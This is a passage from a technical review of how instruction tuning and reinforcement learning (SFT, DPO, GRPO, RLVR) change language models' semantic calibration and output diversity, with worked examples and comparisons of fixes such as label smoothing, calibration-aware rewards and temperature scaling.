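| After SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | 0.442 | +0.031 |

SFT and DPO did roughly equal damage here. RLVR added less, but it came last, when the model had less variety to lose. The base model was already far from a perfect sampler, and the other base models that Jang and colleagues tested also failed on two of the five targets.

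Jang and colleagues checked that the change came from the weights and not from the prompt. Keeping the prompt the same, they added α times the difference between the SFT and base weights to the base model. The distance rose from 0.236 at α = 0 (the base model) to 0.317 at α = 1 (the released SFT model) and 0.410 at α = 1.25.

Further training alone does not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same kind of base model and was trained on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. It scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The harm seems to come from the content of instruction data.

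GPT-4o, the tuned model that Jang and colleagues tested most closely, interpreted the task correctly. When they asked it to write out the probabilities instead of drawing an outcome, its answers were within about 0.03 of the targets. But when they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls. As with the marble problems of Lovering and colleagues, a model could fail this test and still be calibrated on trivia. However, we would expect this concentration on one answer if tuning also concentrated a model's answers to factual questions.

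#### Where variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the variety of outputs through three lines of models that start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, Olmo 3. They drew 16 outputs from each model for each prompt in 15 tasks, from arithmetic to creative writing. A separate network turned each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they used the average distance between these lists as their main measure of variety.

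The Think line learned to reason from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line used a broader mixture of sources, without the reasoning. The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
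|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

The same sequence of methods removed variety at different stages, depending on the data. Think lost almost all of its variety during SFT. Instruct lost less during SFT and more during DPO, and the two models ended with nearly the same amount.

The Instruct line also shows that SFT can add variety. Its SFT stage started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 per cent of its variety, and training on the broader data recovered a median of 40 per cent of what was lost. An objective that always sharpened answers could not have done that, so the data must matter as well as the objective.

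Less variety doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration. On school mathematics, the base model got 56 per cent of single attempts right and the Think model 93 per cent. A model that improves this much should repeat itself more, because it makes fewer different mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, about 83 per cent of the loss of variety remained on a test of following instructions and 38 per cent on a set of programming problems.

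They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens every distribution, whereas semantic calibration is normally measured at a temperature of 1. Their results therefore show where answers become more alike, but only indirectly show where confidence begins to exceed accuracy.

### The dispute over supervised fine-tuning

SFT is the hardest case for the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues. It uses log loss, and they expect models to be calibrated after it, as after pretraining. Their Mistral comparison seems to support this, but Zhu and colleagues found that SFT worsened calibration, and Jang and colleagues found that it moved OLMo-2 further from the stated distributions.

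In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on a collection of instructions from the Tulu 3 project and measured their confidence in the answer choices on MMLU. Here too, calibration got worse after ordinary SFT.

They then tried label smoothing, which changes the training targets. In ordinary training, the token that came next has a target probability of 1 and all others have 0. With a smoothing rate β, that token's target is about 1 − β, and the remaining β is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. Label smoothing reduced calibration error with little effect on accuracy, but the benefit was much smaller for the Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters than for the one with 8 billion.

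The improvement from label smoothing implies that SFT had left the models overconfident on the test questions, despite its use of log loss. Label smoothing is not a proper scoring rule. If the true probability of a token is 0.70 and β is 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives it about 0.63, so smoothing would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

The wording of the Nakkiran paper reflects some of this uncertainty. In the abstract of the November 2025 version, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning". In the abstract on the ICLR website, they attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures". The old phrase did not fit their clearest example, DPO, which trains on pairs of replies without a reinforcement-learning loop. The new phrase is broad enough to include SFT, although their theory does not predict that SFT will break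 calibration on questions like those in its training data. They give no reason for the change, so it is weak evidence that they have changed their minds about SFT.

#### Different measures

The results may conflict partly because the studies measured different quantities. Only the Mistral study tested the SFT stage by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. Studies of option letters require a tuned model to answer with a single letter, although most of its training consisted of conversational replies. Its letter probabilities could become miscalibrated while its free-form answers remain calibrated.

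Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about how tuning affects Mistral's models. Müller and colleagues found that the tuned versions kept their letter probabilities spread out, but Jang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.3's distance on the random draws rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after tuning, which its developers describe as SFT with no RLHF. The two studies may have used different versions of the model.

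This explanation doesn't fully account for the harm, because Zhu and colleagues also found it when they measured the probability of the next word in ordinary text, which doesn't depend on choosing a letter. The conflict is also smaller than it appears, because the Mistral result compares SFT with DPO. SFT could have done moderate harm and DPO much more, as we would expect from the option-letter studies.

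#### Small or one-sided data

SFT may go through a few thousand examples several times, which could make a model overconfident, as repeated training on small datasets did with image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration got worse with each pass, which fits this explanation. So does the smaller harm from LoRA, which limits how much a model can change.

The number of training examples alone can't explain the damage from tuning, and drawing them from a narrow range of sources seems to do more harm than using few of them. The Think models lost 62 per cent of their variety during SFT on 2.3 million examples, which came from only two teachers. The more varied data of the Instruct line restored some of that variety. Alpaca and OpenAssistant differed in the same way when Zhu and colleagues used equal numbers of examples from each.

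#### A changed target

The theory predicts calibration only on the kind of text a model was trained on, and SFT changes that text. Suppose a smaller model learns from replies written by a teacher model. On 100 new questions, the smaller model's most probable answer matches the teacher's reply 85 times but is correct only 70 times, because the two models share some mistakes. Log loss is lowest when the smaller model gives that answer a probability of 0.85. The model is then perfectly calibrated about what the teacher would write, but overconfident by 15 percentage points about which answer is correct.

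The same thing can happen without shared mistakes if the training questions are easier than the test questions. A model trained mostly on questions it can answer will learn to be highly confident, and may stay so on harder ones if it can't tell them apart. Huang and colleagues make a related argument, treating the test questions as lying outside the fine-tuning data. They cite a theorem whose upper limit on calibration error rises as a model's internal features become more alike, and earlier work had found that features do become more alike during fine-tuning. A higher limit allows the error to grow but does not show that it must.

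A change in the training target explains more of the findings than the alternatives do. It accounts for both the difference between Alpaca and OpenAssistant and the recovery of variety in the Instruct line. It also fits the result for Qwen2.5-Coder, which kept its ability to sample after much more log-loss training on non-instruction text. Overfitting probably adds to the problem when developers train on a small dataset several times.

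This explanation would also keep the theory intact, so it needs a test that could count against it. Using the published OLMo-2 checkpoints, researchers could sample fifty replies per question from the base and SFT versions, group them by meaning, and measure calibration on both TriviaQA and instruction data held out from SFT, scoring replies to the held-out instructions against the example replies. If the changed target is the cause, the SFT model should be calibrated on the held-out data and overconfident on TriviaQA. If it is overconfident on both, either the model overfitted or the assumption that log-loss training removes easy errors is wrong.

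## Training runs that isolate the effect of reward

Comparing released models can't show whether reward itself causes overconfidence, because developers usually change the training data and the objective together. Controlled runs, in which a team trains one model with a chosen reward and tracks its confidence, are better evidence. Most of these runs use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and few include a measure of confidence over meanings. Their results are easier to interpret after working out which answers score best under each objective.

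### The best distribution under log loss and under reward

Suppose a model faces thousands of questions that look alike to it. Each has three candidate answers. The first is right on 60 per cent of the questions, the second on 30 per cent and the third on 10 per cent, and the model can't tell which questions are which. If it gives the answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and each right answer earns a reward of 1, then

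average log loss = −(0.6 ln p₁ + 0.3 ln p₂ + 0.1 ln p₃)

average reward = 0.6 p₁ + 0.3 p₂ + 0.1 p₃

The log loss is lowest at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward is highest when the model always gives the first answer.

The two differ because log loss has diminishing returns. A small increase in p₁ lowers the loss at a rate of 0.6/p₁, so the benefit shrinks as p₁ grows. When the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rate is 1 for all three answers, and moving probability between them gains nothing. But each percentage point moved from the second answer to the first adds 0.003 to the average reward, however much the first already has. Putting all the probability on the first answer raises the share of right answers from 46 to 60 per cent.

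Developers often add a penalty for leaving the starting distribution, equal to a weight β times the KL divergence from it. The optimum then has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(average reward of the answer / β)

If the model starts out calibrated, the optimum depends on the weight as follows:

| Penalty weight β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
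| Starting distribution | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.252 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.749 | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.024 | 0.001 |

With a weight of 0.1, the model's semantic confidence is 97 per cent but its accuracy is still 60 per cent, and its log loss has doubled from 0.90 to 1.81. The training is intended to produce this result, because a model that always gives its most probable answer gets more questions right.

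The loss of calibration depends on how hard the questions are. If the first answer were right 95 per cent of the time, giving it every time would cause a calibration error of only 0.05. Reward training could therefore look harmless on school mathematics but leave the same model badly overconfident on harder questions. A short training run may also stop well before it reaches the optimum.

### Preferences instead of correct answers

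The same formula applies to preference optimization, with a reward model's score in place of correctness. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was significantly overconfident after direct preference optimization (DPO). They attribute this to preference collapse, in which a model stops giving the answers that a minority of raters prefer.

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B. The usual statistical model of such comparisons converts this into a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the language model starts by giving each reply half the time, a penalty weight of 1 makes it give A 70 per cent of the time, matching the raters. A weight of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so the model gives A 99.98 per cent of the time. DPO is derived from this objective, so it has the same optimum.

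On this account, the concentration carries over to factual questions. That is plausible, since one network produces both kinds of answer, but the formula does not establish it. Matching the raters exactly would not guarantee calibration either, because a reply that 70 per cent of people prefer may not be right 70 per cent of the time.

Leng, Huang and colleagues proposed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025) that the cause is instead a bias in reward models, which give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, regardless of quality. Even a small bias can have a large effect. If confident wording adds 0.2 to the reward and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds of confident wording rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. A model that used such wording in half its replies would then use it in 88 per cent of them, including wrong ones.

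This bias explains an overconfident tone better than it explains an overconfident distribution. "It's definitely Sydney" and "It might be Sydney" belong to the same semantic class, so a model could switch from the second to the first without changing its class probabilities. The bias would affect semantic confidence only if it also discouraged some answers, such as "I don't know".

### Rising confidence during GRPO

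Most of the recent runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The model writes a group of replies to each question, and a program scores them. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight replies are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

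Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME competition, sampling eight replies to each of the 30 problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Overconfidence, measured as calibration error in only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though RLVR made the model more accurate.

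It is not clear what the 0.88 measures. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of a reply's token probabilities, but a 1,000-token solution could reach 0.88 only if its tokens had an average probability of about 0.9999. An average per token, or a figure the model stated, seems more likely. Either way, it is not the share of replies that reach the same answer. The starting model was already far from calibrated, so reward in this run made overconfidence worse rather than creating it.

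Ma and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons. One is that, without a term that rewards variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows that this policy is optimal, but others are equally good. If "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" both earn a reward of 1, a model that alternates between them does as well as one that always uses the first, so reward doesn't force the model to use one wording. In the three-answer example, it does force one meaning, which is what matters for semantic confidence.

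A model that always gave the right answer would be perfectly calibrated, so this alone doesn't explain overconfidence. Ma and colleagues add that the model's near-certainty on a training question extends to similar questions, where the right answer may be different and the model is less accurate.

Their other reason is a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If more confident replies are more often right, then making right replies more likely also raises average confidence, which is already too high in an overconfident model. But the main calculation leaves out the change in accuracy. If a model with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60 gained one point of confidence and three of accuracy, its calibration would improve. The conflict shows that accuracy training raises confidence, but an overconfident model's calibration gets worse only if confidence rises faster than accuracy.

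### Overconfidence from the algorithm

GRPO can also produce overconfidence when the reward does not favor it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is negative log loss, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability.

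They first simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own rate of "yes" answers, and trained a minimal model that chose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments, where it had to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. They compared GRPO with two other algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other replies in the group. Neither divides by the standard deviation. The table gives calibration errors:

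| Algorithm | Simulated events | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the simulation, GRPO trained the model to predict 0.99 whenever the true probability was above one half and 0.01 whenever it was below. Accuracy, counting any prediction above 0.5 as a "yes", was almost the same for all four algorithms, so it did not reveal this overconfidence.

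The cause is the division by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a group contains the predictions 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, the four rewards lie close together, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If it doesn't, they are spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.52, because the prediction of 0.9 gets a very low reward. Dividing by these numbers multiplies the reward for overconfidence by about 6.6 but the penalty for it by only about 1.9. The average advantages become:

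| Stated probability | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.03 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.44 |

The true probability does best without the division, but the most overconfident prediction does best with it. As the model's predictions rise, the imbalance grows and pushes them higher.

Only part of this carries over to ordinary RLVR, where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose six replies in a group of eight name Canberra and two name Sydney. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.43 whichever city is right, so dividing by it changes the size of the training step without favouring either answer. With only two candidate answers, the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found doesn't arise.

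Dropping the division wouldn't prevent overconfidence there either. Without it, GRPO accurately follows the gradient of the average reward, as PPO and RLOO do, and the average of a right-or-wrong reward is highest when the model always gives its best answer. The algorithms that produced calibrated predictions from a log-loss reward should therefore produce overconfident answers from a correctness reward. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can yield calibrated numerical predictions, provided that the reward is a proper scoring rule and the algorithm does not distort it.

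Those numbers appear in the text of the model's replies, not in how often it gives each reply. A perfectly trained model would state "70 per cent" every time, so that reply's share of all replies would be 1.

### Ranking right replies above wrong ones

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that removing the division does not by itself prevent the loss of calibration. Its GRPO runs omitted both the division and the penalty for leaving the starting distribution, and confidence still became less informative as accuracy improved.

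The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics problems. They measured discrimination by AUROC, here how often a right reply had lower perplexity than a wrong reply to the same question. Low perplexity means that the model gave the reply's tokens a high average log probability. The AUROC fell steadily during GRPO.

They explain this by comparing replies in pairs. For every pair of one right and one wrong reply, GRPO increases the gap between the average log probabilities of their tokens, with the same strength however large the gap already is. Widening one pair's gap can therefore make up for misranking another pair. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 0.2 and 0.1, so both right replies rank first. If training changes the gaps to 2.0 and −0.5, the total gap rises from 0.3 to 1.5, but one pair is now misranked and AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5.

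Their alternative, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), replaces the raw gap t with the loss ln(1 + exp(−t/τ)), where τ is a constant, which they set to 0.5 for the larger model. This loss gives misranked pairs a large weight and pairs with a wide gap very little. In the example, the pair at −0.5 gets about 40 times the weight of the pair at 2.0. CAPO also excludes correct replies to which the starting model assigned very low probability, because they may be lucky guesses, and wrong replies to which it assigned very high probability, because they may contain only a small error.

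On the 2025 AIME, the larger model's AUROC was 0.54 after GRPO and 0.79 after CAPO, and the smaller model's was 0.63 after GRPO and 0.78 after CAPO. CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. An AUROC of 0.54 is barely above chance, so after GRPO the larger model's token probabilities were almost useless for telling its correct replies from its incorrect ones.

The theory shows that GRPO does not guarantee better ranking, but not that it must make ranking worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy examples and sharpens the whole distribution, so that right and wrong replies both become likely, which is consistent with the three-answer example. But the result doesn't show what happened to semantic calibration, because perplexity depends on wording and AUROC uses only the order of the perplexities, not their values. A model whose perplexities can't separate good replies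 from bad ones may still give more consistent answers when it is right.

### What a token probability means after reasoning

Token probabilities in reasoning models may be uninformative for the simpler reason that the token stating the decision almost always has a probability near 1. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied the probability of this token, which might be an option letter or "unsafe". They sampled 64 replies per question from three Qwen3 models before any further training. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6 to 99.9 per cent of replies, depending on the model and dataset.

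Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to the opposite decision. The model switched its decision in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token only restates the conclusion of the text before it. They conclude that reward training could not have fixed calibration, because there were no replies with moderate confidence to reinforce.

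This is a limitation of the measure as much as of the model. If the reasoning varies between attempts, the model might reach one conclusion in seven of ten attempts and another in the other three, each time giving the final token a probability near 1. The split between conclusions would show uncertainty that no single token's probability reflects.

They also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 500 examples per task. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on a set of common-sense questions:

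| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 | 0.195 |
| SFT | 81.3% | 0.060 | 0.187 |
| GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 0.162 |

The last column is the share of answers that were wrong. GRPO lowered the calibration error slightly, but only because the model made fewer mistakes. The model's overconfidence rose relative to its maximum possible value.

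SFT improved calibration here, although it often harms it elsewhere. This difference fits the idea that SFT calibrates a model to whatever text it is trained on, since the target was the correct label rather than a reply written by another model. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because the SFT models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first.

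Yaldiz and colleagues then added a log-loss term for the decision token. The target was a probability of 1 for that token when the answer was right, and an equal probability for every option when it was wrong. The calibration error in the table fell from 0.148 to 0.106, with an accuracy of 82.4 per cent. The target itself still produces some overconfidence. With four options and an answer that is right 60 per cent of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.70 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25).

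### Rewards for a stated confidence

A larger group of methods trains models to write a confidence next to the answer and rewards them for accuracy in both. In RLCR, from Damani and colleagues, the reward is

z − (z − c)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score, which is proper, so for an answer with a chance q of being right the best confidence to state is q. The average reward is then q². In the three-answer example, a model earns most by always giving the first answer and stating 0.6. RLCR therefore rewards an honest number but gives the model no reason to keep varying its answers. Its semantic confidence would still head towards 1.

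Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared these methods on the confidence that models stated. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it both on mathematics and on other subjects, including trivia and graduate-level science:

| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| RLVR | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| RLCR | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.17 |

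Plain RLVR seems to improve calibration on mathematics, but accuracy there also rose, from 55.6 to 66.6 per cent, and the calibration error was close to the share of wrong answers both before and after training. In the other subjects, accuracy fell from 51.4 to 47.2 per cent and the error rose to 0.48, about nine-tenths of the maximum possible at that accuracy. The model had become nearly certain in subjects where training had not improved its accuracy, as would be expected from Ma and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar questions.

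RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's method, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. These extra terms make the reward improper. If both have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 0.6 chance of being right maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.48 in that answer. This push towards underconfidence would partly offset the overconfidence that models show on unfamiliar questions, which may be why the method does best on them.

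Ma and colleagues separate the two objectives instead. They reward the reasoning tokens for a correct answer and the confidence tokens for a good forecast, so neither reward affects the other part. The forecast's target combines the result of that attempt with the share of attempts in the group that were right. If five of eight attempts succeed, that share is 0.625, which is a much steadier target than a single 1 or 0. Averaged over five mathematics tests, calibration error fell from 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, while accuracy matched GRPO's.

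### A reward for agreement between answers

Unlike in the runs described so far, Yu and colleagues measured semantic confidence directly. They compared plain RLVR with a reward that acts on the answer distribution. They trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and tested on that dataset and three others.

Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR) adds a second term to the reward for correctness. For a right reply, this term is the share of the group's other replies that agree with it. For a wrong reply, it is the share that disagree. The term's weight rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose five of eight replies correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital and three name Sydney. At a weight of 1, each Canberra reply gets 1 + 0.57, because it agrees with four of the other seven, and each Sydney reply gets 0.71, because it disagrees with five. If the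 wrong replies had named three different cities, each would have gotten 1.

These are the calibration errors averaged over the four datasets, with exp(−SE) as the confidence:

| Model | Before training | After RLVR | After CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.149 |
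| Qwen3-32B | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.130 |

The three smaller models were already instruction-tuned when the runs began, so the results can't show whether RLVR would damage a calibrated base model.

Plain RLVR changed the averages very little, probably in part because the runs used a small LoRA adapter and lasted only 2,500 steps. At the penalty weight used, 0.01, the optimum in the three-answer example is almost complete certainty, but these models stopped far from any such optimum. RLVR raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on HotpotQA by only two percentage points.

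The averages also hide opposite changes across datasets. Llama's error on HotpotQA fell from 0.295 to 0.257 as its accuracy rose from 19 to 31 per cent. On the three datasets it had not trained on, accuracy hardly changed and the error rose, for example from 0.119 to 0.169 on Natural Questions. Lee and Lee found the same pattern in stated confidence.

CSR cut the error by at least a third in every model, and by half or more in some. It also improved discrimination, raising average AUROC from 0.747 to 0.834 for Llama and from 0.788 to 0.868 for Qwen2.5. Accuracy stayed within two points of plain RLVR's on average. Yu and colleagues also report that CSR was better calibrated than RLCR, but they trained RLCR with supporting passages in the prompt and tested it without them, which may have disadvantaged it.

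Yu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens. Both choices make answers more uniform, so some of the overconfidence reflected in the first column's absolute errors may come from the sampling and not from the weights.

### Uncertainty or a signal of error

A model trained with CSR gives answers that agree when it is probably right and vary when it is probably wrong. This is useful, but it doesn't mean the model gives each answer in proportion to that answer's chance of being right.

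The difference shows up in the optimum. Take a weight of 1 and a large group of replies. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and that answer is right with probability qᵢ, the average reward is

1 + Σ pᵢ² (2qᵢ − 1), summed over the answers

For the three-answer example this is 1 + 0.2p₁² − 0.4p₂² − 0.8p₃². The calibrated distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 earns 1.03, and always giving the first answer earns 1.20. The reward again favours certainty in an answer that is right 60 per cent of the time. If every answer has less than an even chance of being right, all the squared terms are negative, and the best policy is to give a different answer each time.

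At this optimum, semantic confidence would be near 1 whenever the best answer had more than an even chance of being correct, and near 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues support this by proving that the reward is linear in the share of replies that agree, so, like a plain correctness reward, it has no optimum between the extremes.

When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on the agreement term alone, its accuracy fell to about 3 per cent within 2,000 examples because scattering wrong answers earned more reward than finding right ones. For Qwen3-14B, they had to lower the weight to between 0.5 and 0.7 because the original setting reduced accuracy.

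CSR also cut Llama's refusals on HotpotQA from 12.6 per cent of replies to 0.1 per cent. Refusals count as wrong and all mean the same thing, so the reward favours different guesses over a consistent "I don't know". Removing these confident-looking refusals probably explains some of Llama's improvement, but it can't explain the improvement in Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which almost never refused before CSR.

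The trained models remained some way from the two-setting optimum. Qwen2.5's accuracy on TriviaQA still rose with its confidence and stayed close to it across the whole range, which would not happen at that optimum. The short run and the penalty for leaving the starting distribution probably preserved the gradations in confidence. Longer training with the same reward might improve the ranking of answers while making the confidence values less like probabilities. Measuring calibration at several points in a much longer run would test this.

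A reward could instead make the calibrated distribution optimal. Suppose each right reply earned 1 divided by the share of its group that was right. In the three-answer example, the first answer would earn 1/0.6 when right, the second 1/0.3 and the third 1/0.1. Given their chances of being right, all three would earn 1 on average, so the model would gain nothing by shifting probability between them. This is log loss applied to meanings, estimated by sampling. It would work less well with small groups, because a group of eight replies would miss the third answer 43 per cent of the time, and the model would then get no reward when that answer was right.

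None of these runs started from a model trained only to predict text and tracked its semantic calibration during training with reward. Karouzos and colleagues' RL-Zero models, which went straight from base training to reinforcement learning, lost only 7 per cent of their variety. Sampling fifty replies per question at a temperature of 1 from those models and their base model would show whether a correctness reward alone breaks semantic calibration or mainly adds to the loss caused by earlier tuning.

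## What can be recovered from tuned models

If tuning only stretches a model's probabilities, so that doubtful answers still get lower ones than firm answers, a correction to the output can undo the stretching. If tuning makes the model equally certain of everything, no such correction can recover which answers are doubtful. Researchers have tried several repairs that, unlike calibration-aware rewards, leave the tuned weights unchanged. The successes and failures of these repairs are the best evidence of how much information survives.

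### One temperature for every answer

The simplest way to restore calibration is to raise the temperature. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models tuned with RLHF at Anthropic looked miscalibrated when choosing among lettered options. Setting the temperature to 2.5 made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

A temperature of τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. It exactly undoes any tuning that raised all the probabilities to the power τ, but it can't undo other changes. Suppose a calibrated model would give three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

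| Effect of tuning | Probabilities after tuning | Temperature | Probabilities after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpens all options alike | 0.84, 0.15, 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Removes the third option | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 5.4 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 |
| Sharpens, and swaps the first two | 0.15, 0.84, 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |

Changing the temperature can't restore an option whose probability has fallen to zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A network never outputs an exact zero, but a probability of one in a trillion rises only to about 0.00002 at a temperature of 2.5. Rescaling also keeps the options in the same order, so it can make a wrong top answer less likely but can't move another answer above it.

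Tuning can also erase differences in confidence between questions. A model might give its answer to one question a probability of 0.9 and its answer to another 0.5 before tuning, then give both 0.99 afterward, with the rest on a single alternative. The two answers will then have equal probabilities at any temperature. A high enough temperature would lower both to 0.7, which might be the right average, so a low calibration error after rescaling doesn't prove that the information survived.

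#### Temperature and answers grouped by meaning

Lamb and colleagues tested the repair on semantic classes, with ten replies per question from three instruction-tuned models. For each model and dataset, they fitted one temperature on about 60,000 questions with known answers and tested it on 2,000 others. TriviaQA and Natural Questions required the models to answer from memory, while SQuAD supplied a passage containing the answer. The table shows calibration errors for the share of replies in the top class, with bins that hold equal numbers of questions:

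| Model | Questions | Error at the two fixed temperatures | Error at the fitted temperature | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.070, 0.184 | 0.049 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.158, 0.356 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD | 0.042, 0.047 | 0.049 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.165, 0.308 | 0.080 | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.319, 0.487 | 0.155 | 2.41 |
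| Qwen2.5 7B | SQuAD | 0.050, 0.051 | 0.058 | 1.75 |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 0.062, 0.175 | 0.064 | 1.18 |
| Ministral 8B | Natural Questions | 0.087, 0.300 | 0.055 | 1.70 |
| Ministral 8B | SQuAD | 0.060, 0.081 | 0.104 | 1.09 |

The fixed temperatures were 0.5 and 1.0. On the two question sets that the models answered from memory, Lamb and colleagues report larger errors at 1.0. This is odd, because the best fitted values are all above 1 and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the answers further, so the two labels may have been swapped. It is therefore safest to compare fitting with whichever fixed temperature did better, and by that comparison fitting helped in five of the nine cases. The gains were large on Natural Questions. On SQuAD, the models were right about 95 per cent of the time and already well calibrated, and fitting made calibration slightly worse.

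More flexible corrections did worse than a single temperature. Platt scaling gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and shift, and another method uses a small extra network to choose a temperature at each position. On Natural Questions, Llama's error was 0.168 with Platt scaling and 0.149 with the network, against 0.057 with the single temperature. Lamb and colleagues think that the flexible methods waste their capacity on filler words, which greatly outnumber the words that carry the answer. The single temperature's success suggests that the sharpening was fairly even across tokens.

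The temperature Llama needed varied between question sets, though. It was 1.26 for TriviaQA and 2.00 for Natural Questions, where Llama got far fewer answers right. A fitted temperature therefore partly reflects how hard a particular set is, and that information comes from the labelled answers, not from the model. *BaseCal* found that when a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B was fitted on one set of questions and used on another, calibration error was on average 0.089 higher than when it was used on the same set.

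Fitting also improved discrimination in most cases, which is better evidence that information survived tuning. Compared with the better fixed temperature, fitting raised the AUROC of the top share on SQuAD from 0.618 to 0.726 for Qwen and from 0.737 to 0.804 for Llama. On Natural Questions, it lowered the AUROC for Ministral from 0.748 to 0.728.

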